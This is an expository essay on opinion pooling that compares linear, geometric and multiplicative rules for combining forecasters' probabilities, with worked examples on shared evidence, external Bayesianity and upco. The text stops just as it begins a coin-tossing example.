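# Geometric pooling, multiplicative pooling and shared evidence

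## Odds, likelihood ratios and the problem of combining several estimates

Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one. Researchers have studied it formally since at least the 1960s but have not settled on one formula. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a survey of the field, starts with an example of three epidemiologists who have studied the spread of polio in developed nations. They give probabilities of 20%, 60% and 70% that polio will be eradicated by 2030. A health minister who needs a single figure could take the plain average, which is 50%. Other formulas give different figures, and which one the minister should use depends on what the figure is for and how much evidence the epidemiologists share. Much of the dispute is between people who would average the forecasts in some way and people who would multiply them.

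### Credence, odds and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a person's probability for a proposition. Expressing it as odds or log odds makes the arithmetic of evidence easier. The odds of a proposition with probability p are p/(1−p), so a credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, 20% becomes −1.39, 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes +1.39.

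A fall from 11% to 10% and a fall from 1% to one in a million are both about one percentage point, but the second would take much more evidence to justify. Log odds reflect this better than percentages do, because the first fall is a step of 0.1 in log odds and the second is a step of 9.2.

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing a credence when evidence comes in. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

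posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. A patient comes from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 100 people, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick, which is about 43%.

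In log odds, the multiplication becomes addition. The patient's log odds start at −1.39, the test adds 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), and the total is −0.29. Anyone who knows that a doctor moved from 20% to 43% can subtract the first log odds from the second to find that the doctor's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 3, without knowing what the evidence was.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

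Suppose the patient takes a second test, and it too is positive. It is tempting to multiply by 3 again. The exact rule for two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, and a hypothesis H is slightly different:

likelihood ratio of both = [P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not H)] × [P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | not H and E1)]

The second factor is the likelihood ratio of the second result given the first. It equals the second test's ordinary likelihood ratio if the two results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other. The ratios then multiply to 9, the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability of sickness rises to 69%.

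At the other extreme, the laboratory has printed the first result twice. The second factor is then 1 and the probability stays at 43%. Most real cases fall somewhere between. For example, if both tests react to the same harmless antibody, a healthy person who tests positive once might have an 80% chance of testing positive again, while a sick person who tests positive once has a 95% chance. The second factor is then 95/80, about 1.2, and the probability rises to 47%. Each test taken alone still has a likelihood ratio of 3. Calculating the second factor also requires knowing how the two results are correlated, which cannot be worked out from each test's own error rates.

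Conditional independence is easy to confuse with plain independence, and the difference matters for reading a panel of forecasts. In the earlier example of two conditionally independent tests, the patient has a 42% chance of a positive result before any testing. After one positive result, the chance that the second test is positive rises to 56%, because the first result has made sickness more likely. The results are therefore correlated, even though neither influences the other. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) makes the same point with a trial. Two jurors each watch the defendant and notice behaviour that suggests guilt. Learning what one juror saw raises the probability of guilt, which raises the probability that the other juror saw something incriminating. If we already knew whether the defendant was guilty, learning what one juror saw would not change the probability of what the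 other saw.

The argument also applies to reported credences. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, note that when one colleague reports a high credence, a second becomes more likely to report one too, even if the two reports are independent given the truth. Agreement among forecasters is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that they have read the same things, since good forecasters with entirely separate evidence also tend to agree because their evidence reflects the same facts. Any correlation that remains once the truth is known invalidates the multiplication.

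That remaining correlation can arise in several ways. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe a patient who gets the same diagnosis from more than one doctor. The doctors may have looked at the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. Any of these can produce the same run of matching diagnoses, but each needs its own model. Earlier experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing the redundancy when sources share evidence.

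In their worked case, two friends, Alex and Jessie, both say there will be a storm tomorrow. Each relays a weather report, imperfectly, and a weather report is right 80% of the time. You start at 50%, and hearing Alex takes you to 68%. Hearing Jessie as well takes you to 82% if she used a different report, but only to 76% if both used the same one. The likelihood ratio for Jessie's statement is about 2.1 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second. Her statement is still evidence in the second case because Alex might have garbled the report, and her agreement makes it more likely that the report did predict a storm. Reading the shared report yourself would take you to 80%, so no number of friends relaying it could take you higher, whereas two friends with separate reports take you to 82%.

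Dependence can also strengthen evidence. Pilditch and colleagues review results on measuring devices whose reliability is unknown. Repeated positive readings from one device raise confidence that the device works, and in some conditions this makes them more persuasive than the same number of readings from different devices. In general, as Dietrich and List (2014) write in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, the combined strength of two correlated pieces of information is not the product of their likelihoods. The size and direction of the error from multiplying them depend on the case.

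### Three things one might want from a pooled number

Some of the disagreement about pooling comes from people solving different problems. One problem is to represent the opinion of a group. For example, a company board may need a position on whether its product is dangerous, or a government may want a summary of what its advisers think. The members can go on disagreeing in private. For this purpose, it can be reasonable to judge a formula by its fairness. Dietrich and List point out that a fair procedure might give every member equal weight even when some are known to be more competent, which would be an odd choice if the only aim were to get the answer right. Easwaran and colleagues observe that work on this problem also commonly assumes the members have already met, explained their reasons and stopped revising their views.

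The second task, which comes earlier in the process, is to decide what to believe now, given your own credence and what you have heard other people think. Easwaran and colleagues set out to solve this problem. In principle Bayes' theorem covers it. You treat the other person's number as evidence and ask how much more probable it is that they would report, say, 20% if the event is going to happen than if it is not. In practice hardly anyone has such likelihoods to hand, which is why people look for shortcuts. With just two yes-or-no questions and one colleague whose credences come in steps of 25 percentage points, you would already need opinions about 140 combinations of facts and colleague's credences. With two colleagues and steps of 10 points, there are more than 300,000. You also cannot have had prior views about what a particular person would say if you have only just met them.

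A third, more ambitious aim is for the pooled number to be the credence of someone who had seen all the members' evidence. Dietrich opens with a group whose members all give a hypothesis 70%. What the group should say depends on their shared prior, which is the probability supported by the evidence they all hold, before anyone's private evidence is added. Dietrich assumes that the private evidence is conditionally independent. If the members started from a shared prior of 50%, each has found evidence for the hypothesis, and the group should go above 70%. If they started from 90%, each has found evidence against it, and the group should go below 70%. If they started from 70%, the group should stay there.

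The blog post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* illustrates this with a coin. Jane and James both think there is an 80% chance that the coin is fair, and know that if it is unfair it lands heads 75% of the time. They each flip it five times, separately. If Jane gets five heads and James gets four heads and a tail, Jane's credence that the coin is unfair rises from 20% to 65%, and James's rises from 20% to 39%. The average of the two is 52%, but someone who had seen all ten flips would be at 83%, higher than either of them. James's flips are evidence that the coin is unfair because they raised his credence, even though he still thinks it is more likely to be fair.

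A formula that uses only people's current credences cannot do this job in general, because it leaves out the credences they started with. This is Dietrich's main objection to the classic approach to pooling, and it is hard to answer for the third task. Dietrich accepts that the objection has much less force against someone who only wants a fair summary.

The tasks do overlap. In one proposal for finding a group's opinion, the members repeatedly revise their opinions in response to each other until they converge. In another, the supra-Bayesian approach, a hypothetical outside decision-maker learns every member's credence and updates on all of them by Bayes' theorem. This approach is elegant, but it requires a prior for the outsider and a likelihood for every possible set of reports, and Dietrich suspects that getting a group to agree on those could be harder than the original pooling problem.

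### Three pooling rules and three forecasters

Most proposals belong to one of three families:

- Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities.
- Geometric pooling, or logarithmic pooling, takes a weighted average of the log odds, with weights that sum to one.
- Multiplicative pooling multiplies the forecasters' probabilities for each hypothesis, times a fixed calibrating factor, and rescales the results to sum to one.

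These definitions of geometric and multiplicative pooling suit a yes-or-no question. Geometric pooling also works for longer lists if one averages the log odds between each pair of hypotheses. The simplest multiplicative rule, upco, has no calibrating factor and, for a yes-or-no question, multiplies everyone's odds. A large part of the case for geometric pooling is external Bayesianity, a property that concerns evidence everybody sees.

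The rules barely differ on many textbook examples. With equal weights, the three epidemiologists' 20%, 60% and 70% pool to 50% under the linear rule, 49% under the geometric rule and 47% under upco. In Dietrich and List's example of a panel of climate experts at 30%, 50% and 70%, all three rules give exactly 50%. Forecasts on opposite sides of 50% largely cancel out under all three rules, but the rules can differ much more when every forecast is on the same side.

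Suppose three forecasters each give an event a probability of 20%. All three have read the same published material, which on its own supports a probability of 5%. In odds, this shared prior is 1 to 19 and each forecaster's estimate is 1 to 4. Each forecaster's other evidence must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 19/4, or 4.75, in favour of the event. In log odds, each estimate has risen from −2.94 to −1.39, an increase of ln 4.75, or about 1.56.

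One could argue that the pooled probability should be 20%, since all three people give that estimate. One could also argue for less, because three people have looked into the matter and each thinks the event is four times as likely not to happen as to happen. Or one could argue for more, because all three have seen evidence that moved them up from 5%, and they may not have seen the same evidence. We can't tell from the figures of 20% and 5% whether their evidence was the same.

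## The case for averaging log odds

Geometric pooling gives 20% for the three forecasters who each say 20%, because the average of three identical log odds is the same log odds. The calculation doesn't use the 5% that the published material supports. One argument for the rule is that it leaves unanimous forecasts unchanged, but its defenders have a better one, about what happens to the pooled figure when every forecaster receives the same new piece of evidence.

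### The formula

With any number of hypotheses, geometric pooling takes two steps. First, for each hypothesis, take the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities. Then rescale the results so that they sum to one:

pooled P(h) = c × P1(h)^w1 × P2(h)^w2 × … × Pn(h)^wn

The weights w1 to wn are zero or more and sum to one, and c is the number that makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. With equal weights, the first step multiplies the n probabilities and takes the nth root of the product.

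Neyman (2024) works through a weather forecast in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis in computer science. One expert gives sunny, cloudy and rainy probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. The geometric means are 15:3:2, so the pooled forecast is 75% sunny, 15% cloudy and 10% rainy.

For a yes-or-no question, the formula is the same thing as averaging log odds. Let g be the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for "yes", and g′ the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for "no". After rescaling, the pooled probability of "yes" is g/(g + g′), so the pooled odds are g/g′. A ratio of products is a product of ratios, which means that g/g′ is also the weighted geometric mean of the individual odds. Taking logarithms gives:

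pooled log odds = w1 × (log odds of forecaster 1) + … + wn × (log odds of forecaster n)

Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 50%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 22.4%, and the geometric mean of the complements, 90% and 50%, is 67.1%. These sum to 89.4%, so both must be divided by 89.4% to make them sum to 100%, which turns the 22.4% into 25%. Using odds takes fewer steps. The forecasters' odds are 1/9 and 1, and their geometric mean is 1/3, which is equivalent to a probability of 25%.

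The formula requires every forecaster to give every hypothesis a probability above zero. A single zero rules a hypothesis out for the whole group, and if every hypothesis gets a zero from somebody, no positive probability remains to rescale. Very small probabilities also have a lot of influence, which Neyman counts as an advantage. In his example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it 0.04% and each of the others 49.98%. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The third bed gets 49.98% from the plain average and 94.6% from the geometric pool.

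That is better than 49.98%. But the two experts looked under different beds, so their evidence is separate. Someone who started with no preference among the beds and then looked under both of those would give the third one 99.8%.

### When new evidence reaches everyone

Suppose a group has to combine its opinions and also expects to see the result of an experiment. The members can each update on the result and then pool, or they can pool first and then update the pooled opinion (Wagner 2010, *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*). A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same answer. Albert Madansky introduced the idea in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964) as an axiom of group rationality, under which the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

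The proof that geometric pooling has this property is short. Let L(h) be the probability of the evidence if hypothesis h is true, and assume that everyone agrees on L. By Bayes' theorem, each forecaster's updated probability for h is proportional to P(h) × L(h). Pooling the updated probabilities therefore gives something proportional to

[P1(h) L(h)]^w1 × … × [Pn(h) L(h)]^wn = P1(h)^w1 × … × Pn(h)^wn × L(h)^(w1 + … + wn)

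The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L(h). Pooling first and then updating also gives the product of the P terms times L(h). Two sets of probabilities that are proportional and both sum to one must be identical, which completes the proof. Equivalently, adding the same number to everybody's log odds adds that number to the average.

The sum of the weights determines how many times pooling counts evidence that all the forecasters share. In upco every forecaster has a weight of one, so with three forecasters the weights sum to three. If all three had read a report with a likelihood ratio of 6 before pooling, that report would multiply the group's odds by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216.

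The two forecasters at 10% and 50% show how the rules differ. Both read a new report with a likelihood ratio of 6, which moves the first to 40% and the second to 86%.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 72% | 63% |
| Geometric, equal weights | 67% | 67% |
| Upco | 40% | 80% |

Dietrich and List worry that people could manipulate the result if it depends on the order of pooling and updating. In the linear group, somebody who had an early copy of the report and wanted a high figure would hold it back until the group had pooled. In the upco group, the same person would circulate it beforehand. Such people might well think they were improving the group's opinion, but the group would still have to decide which of the two figures was better. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, mention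 a related case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which members try to gain influence by insisting that the group pool before the result of an experiment is known. An externally Bayesian group also has the practical benefit of not having to meet again when the data arrive, since anyone can update the pooled figure.

All of this assumes that the members agree on how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. They may start from quite different credences, but they must accept the same L. That is reasonable when the hypotheses are possible biases of a coin and the evidence is a series of tosses, but much less so when the evidence is an argument or a historical analogy.

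### Whether any other rule has the property

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling with non-negative weights that sum to one is the only externally Bayesian rule. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) found a wider family of externally Bayesian rules under weaker conditions. In this family, the pooled probability is the weighted geometric mean multiplied by a fixed function of the hypothesis, and some weights can be negative as long as the weights sum to one.

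The fixed function tilts the result towards some hypotheses regardless of what the members think. A second axiom, unanimity preservation, removes the tilt. It requires that if all members hold exactly the same opinions, the group holds them too, whereas a tilted rule would give the group different opinions.

Both results also require that, apart from rescaling, the group's probability for a hypothesis depend only on the hypothesis and the probabilities members give it. Faria and Smith call this "strong and rather arbitrary". Without it, the weights can vary with the set of opinions. Dietrich and List explain that the only remaining restriction is that the weights stay the same whenever shared evidence would turn one set of opinions into another. For a yes-or-no question, shared evidence moves everyone's log odds by the same amount, so the gaps between forecasters do not change. A rule that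 used those gaps to give less weight to outliers would therefore still be externally Bayesian.

Faria and Smith also state the theorems for problems with at least four distinguishable possibilities, and yes-or-no questions have only two. With two, the median is a simple counterexample. Suppose three forecasters are at 10%, 50% and 60%, so their median is 50%. A shared report with a likelihood ratio of 6 moves them to 40%, 86% and 90%. The new median is 86%, the same result as updating the original median on the report. The median also equals the shared forecast when all the forecasters agree.

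Dietrich and List conclude that the extra axioms needed for uniqueness are technical and not very compelling in their own right, so geometric pooling still lacks a fully convincing axiomatic derivation. This seems right. External Bayesianity gives a group that expects shared news a good reason to avoid averaging probabilities with fixed weights, but a weaker reason to prefer the average of the log odds to their median.

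### An argument from scoring

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) arrive at geometric pooling in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* without appealing to new evidence. Suppose someone will pay you according to the logarithmic scoring rule, under which your score is the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to whatever happens. You know nothing about the subject but can consult the experts who gave 10% and 50%.

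If you repeat the figure of an expert picked at random, you score −1.50 on average if the event happens and −0.40 if it doesn't. If you report the geometric pool of 25% instead, you score −1.39 or −0.29, which is 0.11 better in either case. No other report guarantees as large an improvement.

The result holds for any number of experts and for unequal weights, but it depends on the scoring rule. Under a quadratic rule, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, the same reasoning gives the plain average of the probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment about which differences between probabilities matter. Someone who chooses logarithmic scoring treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, so it would be odd for them to use a pooling method that nearly erases the difference. The argument doesn't show that the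 experts' combined evidence supports the pooled figure.

### People with identical information

Dietrich and List's own defence of the rule starts from the information behind the forecasts. In one of their cases, all the members have the same information, and any differences between their forecasts come from how they interpret it. A panel might be in this position after its members have exchanged papers and talked everything through.

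Unanimity preservation makes sense for such a panel. If all the members say 90%, they have read the same evidence in the same way, so the group has no reason to give a different probability. External Bayesianity also makes sense, because a new report that everybody reads is one piece of evidence and the group should count it once.

Neither property is appealing if the members have separate private evidence. Dietrich's example of the group whose members all say 70% shows why unanimity preservation fails. The argument for external Bayesianity fails too, because the members don't all learn the same thing. If each of n members privately gets a separate piece of evidence with the same likelihood function L, the combined effect is Lⁿ. For this case Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with the axiom of individualwise Bayesianity, which leads to multiplicative pooling.

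The argument supports the two properties better than it supports the rule, since other rules can have both. It also doesn't show that the pooled figure is accurate. If two people with the same information say 10% and 50%, averaging their log odds gives 25%. This is a compromise between two readings of the evidence, and neither property gives a reason to think it is closer to the truth than either reading.

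### Averaging everyone's evidence

Neyman offers another way to understand the rule. If the forecasters share a prior, the average of their log odds is

pooled log odds = prior log odds + average of the log likelihood ratios

The pooled figure is therefore the credence a forecaster would have if their evidence were as strong as the average of everyone's. The three forecasters at 20% all have equally strong evidence, so the pooled figure is also 20%.

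Neyman then asks why one would average the evidence rather than add it up, which would use all of it. He answers with the example of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts forecast whether it will land heads tomorrow, and both start at 1/2. Each sees one practice flip come up heads and moves to 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the pooled forecast should be 2/3, which is what geometric pooling gives. If they watched different flips, they have seen two heads between them and the pooled forecast should be 3/4, so geometric pooling's 2/3 is too low.

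Adding the log odds doesn't work for the separate flips either. It turns two sets of 2 to 1 odds into 4 to 1, or 80%, when the right answer is 75%. Both practice flips depend on the coin's bias, so they remain correlated even once we know how tomorrow's flip lands. The right answer here lies between the average and the sum.

Averaging can also go wrong when only one forecaster has new evidence. Suppose two of the three forecasters have read only the published material and say 5%, while the third has also found something new and says 20%. Someone who had seen everything would say 20%. The geometric pool is 8%, because the rule averages one likelihood ratio of 4.75 with two of 1. Each further person who has read only the published material pulls the pool closer to 5%, although none of them has any evidence against the event. Giving all the weight to the third forecaster would solve this, but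 we would have to know who had the new evidence.

### Fixed weights and forecasting skill

Evidence about an event is often also evidence about who is good at forecasting. Faria and Smith report the statistician Dennis Lindley's complaint that settling a group's weights in advance looks perverse. As evidence comes in, the group should presumably shift weight to the members who predicted it better.

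In the example of the forecasters at 10% and 50%, the likelihood ratio of 6 could arise because the report had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The first forecaster would then have given the report a 15% chance of appearing, and the second 35%. If the group started with equal weights and now changes them in proportion to these probabilities, the weights become 0.3 and 0.7. Geometric pooling of the updated credences then gives 76%, whereas pooling first and updating afterwards gave 67%, so the rule is no longer externally Bayesian.

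Linear pooling does better on this test. With the new weights it gives 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 86% = 72%, the same as when the group pooled first. It failed in the table because the weights were held fixed. This is a serious reason not to treat external Bayesianity as a decisive advantage of the geometric rule, particularly if the forecasters are rival models and exactly one of them is correct. Bayes' theorem then requires shifting weight towards the model that predicted the data better.

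The reply in other situations is that the second forecaster expected the report more only because she thought the event more likely, and both forecasters have already used the report as evidence for the event. If the geometric rule also raises her weight, the group's odds rise by a factor of about 9.3, even though everyone agrees that the report's likelihood ratio is 6.

Faria and Smith try to keep external Bayesianity while making the weights more flexible. The members first agree on which variables influence which others. They then pool their probabilities for each variable separately, given its causes, and can use different weights for different variables. A meteorologist might get more weight on whether there will be a drought, and an agronomist on whether the harvest will fail if there is one. The weights for one variable can also depend on the values of earlier ones. The group then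 gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating, as long as the evidence leaves the agreed structure intact. This answers part of Lindley's complaint, but only for groups that can agree on a causal diagram, and many groups that disagree about probabilities will disagree about that too.

### Merging outcomes

In Neyman's weather example, the pooled probability of sun was 75%. If the experts had been asked only whether it would be sunny, they would have said 60% and 75%, and the geometric pool of those is 68%.

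The difference arises because the first expert thinks cloud is much more likely than rain and the second thinks the opposite. When two people disagree about how to divide up an outcome, the geometric means of the parts sum to less than the geometric mean of the whole, so rescaling gives the other outcomes a larger share. Splitting "not sunny" into parts can therefore raise the pooled probability of sun but never lower it, which gives whoever writes the list of outcomes some influence over the answer. Linear pooling gives 67.5% with or without the split, and Dietrich and List count its immunity to this kind of agenda-setting among its practical advantages.

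The blog post *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* suggests the reply that merging outcomes too early causes trouble for Bayesian updating itself. It describes a system that split an update into several steps, when only one of three outcomes mattered. Summarising each step as evidence for or against that outcome before combining the steps gave very poor results, because the likelihood of evidence under a merged outcome depends on how probable its parts were to begin with.

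Suppose both experts agree that the barometer has a 10% chance of falling if tomorrow will be sunny, 20% if it will be cloudy and 80% if it will be rainy. The first expert thinks "not sunny" nearly always means cloud, so for her the barometer has a 26% chance of falling if it won't be sunny. The second expert thinks it usually means rain, which makes the chance 68%. They agree about the barometer but have different likelihood ratios for the yes-or-no question, 2.6 and 6.8 against sun. External Bayesianity assumes a common likelihood, which the experts no longer have once cloudy and rainy are merged into "not sunny".

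In this example, we should therefore use the three-outcome version. But this reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because we could also divide rain into drizzle and downpour, and the pooled probability of sun would rise again if the experts disagreed about those. A sensible precaution is to fix the partition before anyone gives a forecast, and to make it fine enough that the forecasters agree on what the likely evidence would show.

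### Agreement that never strengthens a belief

For a yes-or-no question, the geometric pool always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast, so if ten people separately arrive at 90%, the pool is 90%, the same as for one person. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge at the end of their paper that if two experts use different evidence to reach the same small probability, it may be sensible for the pooled probability to be even smaller.

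With more than two hypotheses, the pooled probability of one of them can be higher than any expert's. Both experts gave the third bed 49.98%, but its pooled probability was 94.6% because they disagreed about the other two beds. If they had agreed about all three, the pooled probabilities would have been the same as theirs.

Dietrich and List answer that people with identical information have nothing to add to one another, so their agreement should not strengthen the pooled forecast. This is a sound defence of the rule for those people, but the objection still holds for everyone else. One common fix is extremizing, which multiplies the average log odds by a factor above one. The weights then sum to more than one, so any evidence that all the forecasters had already seen is also counted that many times.

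## The case for multiplying odds

Extremizing the average of forecasters' log odds by a factor equal to the number of forecasters gives the sum of their log odds, which is equivalent to multiplying their odds together. Easwaran and colleagues named this rule upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". They offer it as a shortcut for Bayes' theorem, which they still regard as the correct standard.

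If you give a claim probability p and a colleague gives it q, your new credence under upco is:

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

A third person's probability r adds a factor of r to the first product and a factor of 1 − r to the second.

The formula is much older than its name. Easwaran and colleagues trace it to an 1857 article by George Boole on combining the testimony of witnesses. Robert Winkler in 1968, Peter Morris in the 1970s and Robert Bordley in 1982 developed multiplicative rules for combining the opinions of experts. In Bordley's version, a decision-maker polls the experts and can give each a different weight as an exponent.

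### The likelihoods behind the rule

Upco gives exactly the Bayesian answer when a colleague's probability of reporting q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false.

Suppose she rounds her credence to the nearest 10%. If the claim is true, she has no chance of reporting 0%, a 1/55 chance of reporting 10%, a 2/55 chance of reporting 20%, and so on up to a 10/55 chance of reporting 100%. (The numbers from 1 to 10 sum to 55.) If the claim is false, the same chances run in the opposite order. A report of 80% then has a probability of 8/55 if the claim is true and 2/55 if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 4, which is also the odds of 80%. If she can report any number between 0 and 1, a report of q has a probability density of 2q if the claim is true and 2(1 − q) if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is again q/(1 − q).

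These chances describe a colleague whose most likely report is complete certainty, but the rule also works for more cautious people. We can multiply both densities by any positive function of q, provided each still sums to one, because the function cancels when we take the ratio. Suppose, for example, that a colleague nearly always reports something close to 50%. Upco still gives the right answer if she is four times as likely to say 80% when the claim is true as when it is false, even if she rarely says 80% in either case.

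It isn't obvious why a colleague's reports would behave like this. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, call the example with the 55ths "somewhat mysterious" and supply a more natural one. Suppose the colleague started at 50%, found some evidence and updated on it by Bayes' theorem. Her starting odds were 1, so the odds she now reports equal the likelihood ratio of her evidence. Multiplying your odds by hers gives the same result as if she had shown you the evidence. If she had started anywhere else, her reported odds would combine her evidence with her starting odds.

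With several colleagues, you also need their reports to be conditionally independent, so that the likelihood ratios multiply. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) say that upco is exactly right if the forecasters are well calibrated, they all started from a prior of 50%, and their evidence is conditionally independent. They also warn that rules can give very different probabilities and still agree about which side of 50% the answer lies on. For a yes-or-no question, upco and the equal-weight geometric pool always agree about the side, so counting how often each one leans the right way cannot show which is better.

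### Agreement as evidence

The philosopher David Christensen describes a doctor who has calculated the dose of a drug for a patient. She knows she sometimes makes mistakes in calculation, so she is 97% confident in her answer. An equally qualified colleague independently calculates the same dose and is 96% confident in it. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though a second calculation has just confirmed her own. Upco multiplies their odds, about 32.3 to 1 and 24 to 1, to get 776 to 1, or more than 99.8%.

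Easwaran and colleagues use the word synergy for cases like this, in which the new credence lies outside the range of the original ones. The argument that the first doctor should become more confident requires only that her colleague was more likely to report 96% if the dose is right than if it is wrong. It works even if the likelihoods differ from upco's, because by Bayes' theorem any such report raises the first doctor's credence unless she was already certain.

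How far it should rise is much less certain. Suppose both doctors used the hospital's dosing table, and one percentage point of each doctor's doubt comes from the possibility of a misprint in it. If the table were misprinted, both would have got the same wrong answer, so the second doctor's agreement is no evidence against a misprint. The first doctor's confidence should then rise only to about 99%, and agreement from more colleagues who used the same table shouldn't raise it above that.

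Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who defended averaging in the 1980s, thought it natural to require that a group adopt any probability its members all agree on. Easwaran and colleagues reply that, for someone deciding what to believe, this would mean never treating another person's agreement as evidence. In one of their examples, two friends are each 60% confident that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay, not Paraguay. Upco raises both to 69%. That seems reasonable if they learned this in different places, but less so if they are both half-remembering the same lesson.

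They also suggest why averaging has seemed more natural than it should. Philosophers who write about disagreement tend to choose examples in which one person is as confident that a claim is true as the other is that it is false. If you say 80% and I say 20%, any rule that treats the two of us alike, and treats the claim and its denial alike, must give 50%, so such examples don't show how the rules differ. With forecasts of 40% and 90%, the average is 65% but upco gives 86%. Upco counts the 90% forecast as much stronger evidence because its odds are 9 to 1 in favour, while the odds for 40% are only 3 to 2 against.

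Upco also reproduces a familiar result about voting. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any single juror. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time. We can treat a vote for guilt as a credence of 80% in guilt and a vote for innocence as a credence of 20%. Under upco, each pair of opposing votes cancels out, and each remaining vote for guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 4. A vote of 10 to 0 for guilt therefore gives the same odds as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, about a million to one.

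Averaging gives 80% for the unanimous jury and just over 50% for the divided one, whether we average probabilities or log odds. Many people would agree at least that the unanimous verdict is much safer. Easwaran and colleagues insist that the two verdicts are equally strong if the jurors are independent, and they are right. But 2,010 independent jurors who are each right 80% of the time should split about 1,608 to 402. A vote of 1,010 to 1,000 would be overwhelming evidence that the jurors are less reliable than we thought, or that something has influenced many of them at once. Upco cannot use a strange pattern of reports as evidence about the forecasters.

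### When only one person learns something

Dietrich and List argue for multiplying probabilities without any model of what people are likely to report. Their starting axiom, individualwise Bayesianity, requires that the group end up with the same opinion whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), which uses a version of the axiom for two inputs, contrasts it with external Bayesianity, which concerns evidence that reaches every input.

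Suppose that, of the same two forecasters at 10% and 50%, only the one at 10% reads the report, which has a likelihood ratio of 6. She moves to 40%, and the other forecaster stays at 50%.

| Rule | She reads it, then they pool | They pool, then the group reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 45% | 72% |
| Geometric, equal weights | 45% | 67% |
| Upco | 40% | 40% |

The geometric rule gives each forecaster half the weight, so a report that only one of them has read multiplies the group's odds by the square root of 6, or about 2.4. Dietrich and List worry about manipulation here, as they do with external Bayesianity, because someone who wanted a high figure could keep the report from that forecaster until after the pooling.

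They prove that multiplicative rules are the only ones that satisfy the axiom, for forecasters who give every hypothesis a probability above zero. It is easy to see that multiplicative rules do satisfy it. If member i learns evidence with likelihood function L before pooling, the pooled probabilities are proportional to

P0 × P1 × … × (Pi × L) × … × Pn

where P0 is the calibrating factor. If the group learns the evidence afterwards, they are proportional to (P0 × P1 × … × Pn) × L, which is the same product.

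To prove that no other rule satisfies the axiom, take any rule that does. Start with a group in which every member spreads their probability evenly over the hypotheses, and call the group's opinion under this rule P0. Now change the first member's opinion to P1. Someone with an even spread would reach P1 by learning evidence whose likelihoods were proportional to P1. By the axiom, the group's opinion must change as if the whole group had learned that evidence, so it becomes proportional to P0 × P1. Changing the second member's opinion to P2 in the same way makes it proportional to P0 × P1 × P2. After we do this for all n members, we have the multiplicative rule, with P0 as its calibrating factor.

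The axiom does not determine P0. Dietrich and List obtain upco by also requiring indifference preservation, which means that if every member spreads their probability evenly over the hypotheses, the group does too. This makes P0 uniform. They find the requirement plausible only if the members have no shared background information.

A pooling rule cannot in general satisfy both individualwise Bayesianity and external Bayesianity. Suppose all n members learn the same piece of evidence. If we apply individualwise Bayesianity to each member in turn, the group's opinion must change as if it had learned n separate pieces of evidence with the same likelihoods. Under external Bayesianity, the group's opinion must update on the evidence only once.

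Easwaran and colleagues note one exception, for evidence that only rules out some of the hypotheses. If everyone learns that a horse has dropped out of a race, they each give that horse a probability of zero and keep the ratios between the other horses' probabilities the same. Upco then gives the same result however many people have heard the news.

### Forty tosses of a coin

An example from Pettigrew and Weisberg shows how multiplication can recover evidence that nobody has shared. You and a friend have a coin that may be biased, and you both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. You each toss it 20 times in private. You get 5 heads and your friend gets 15.

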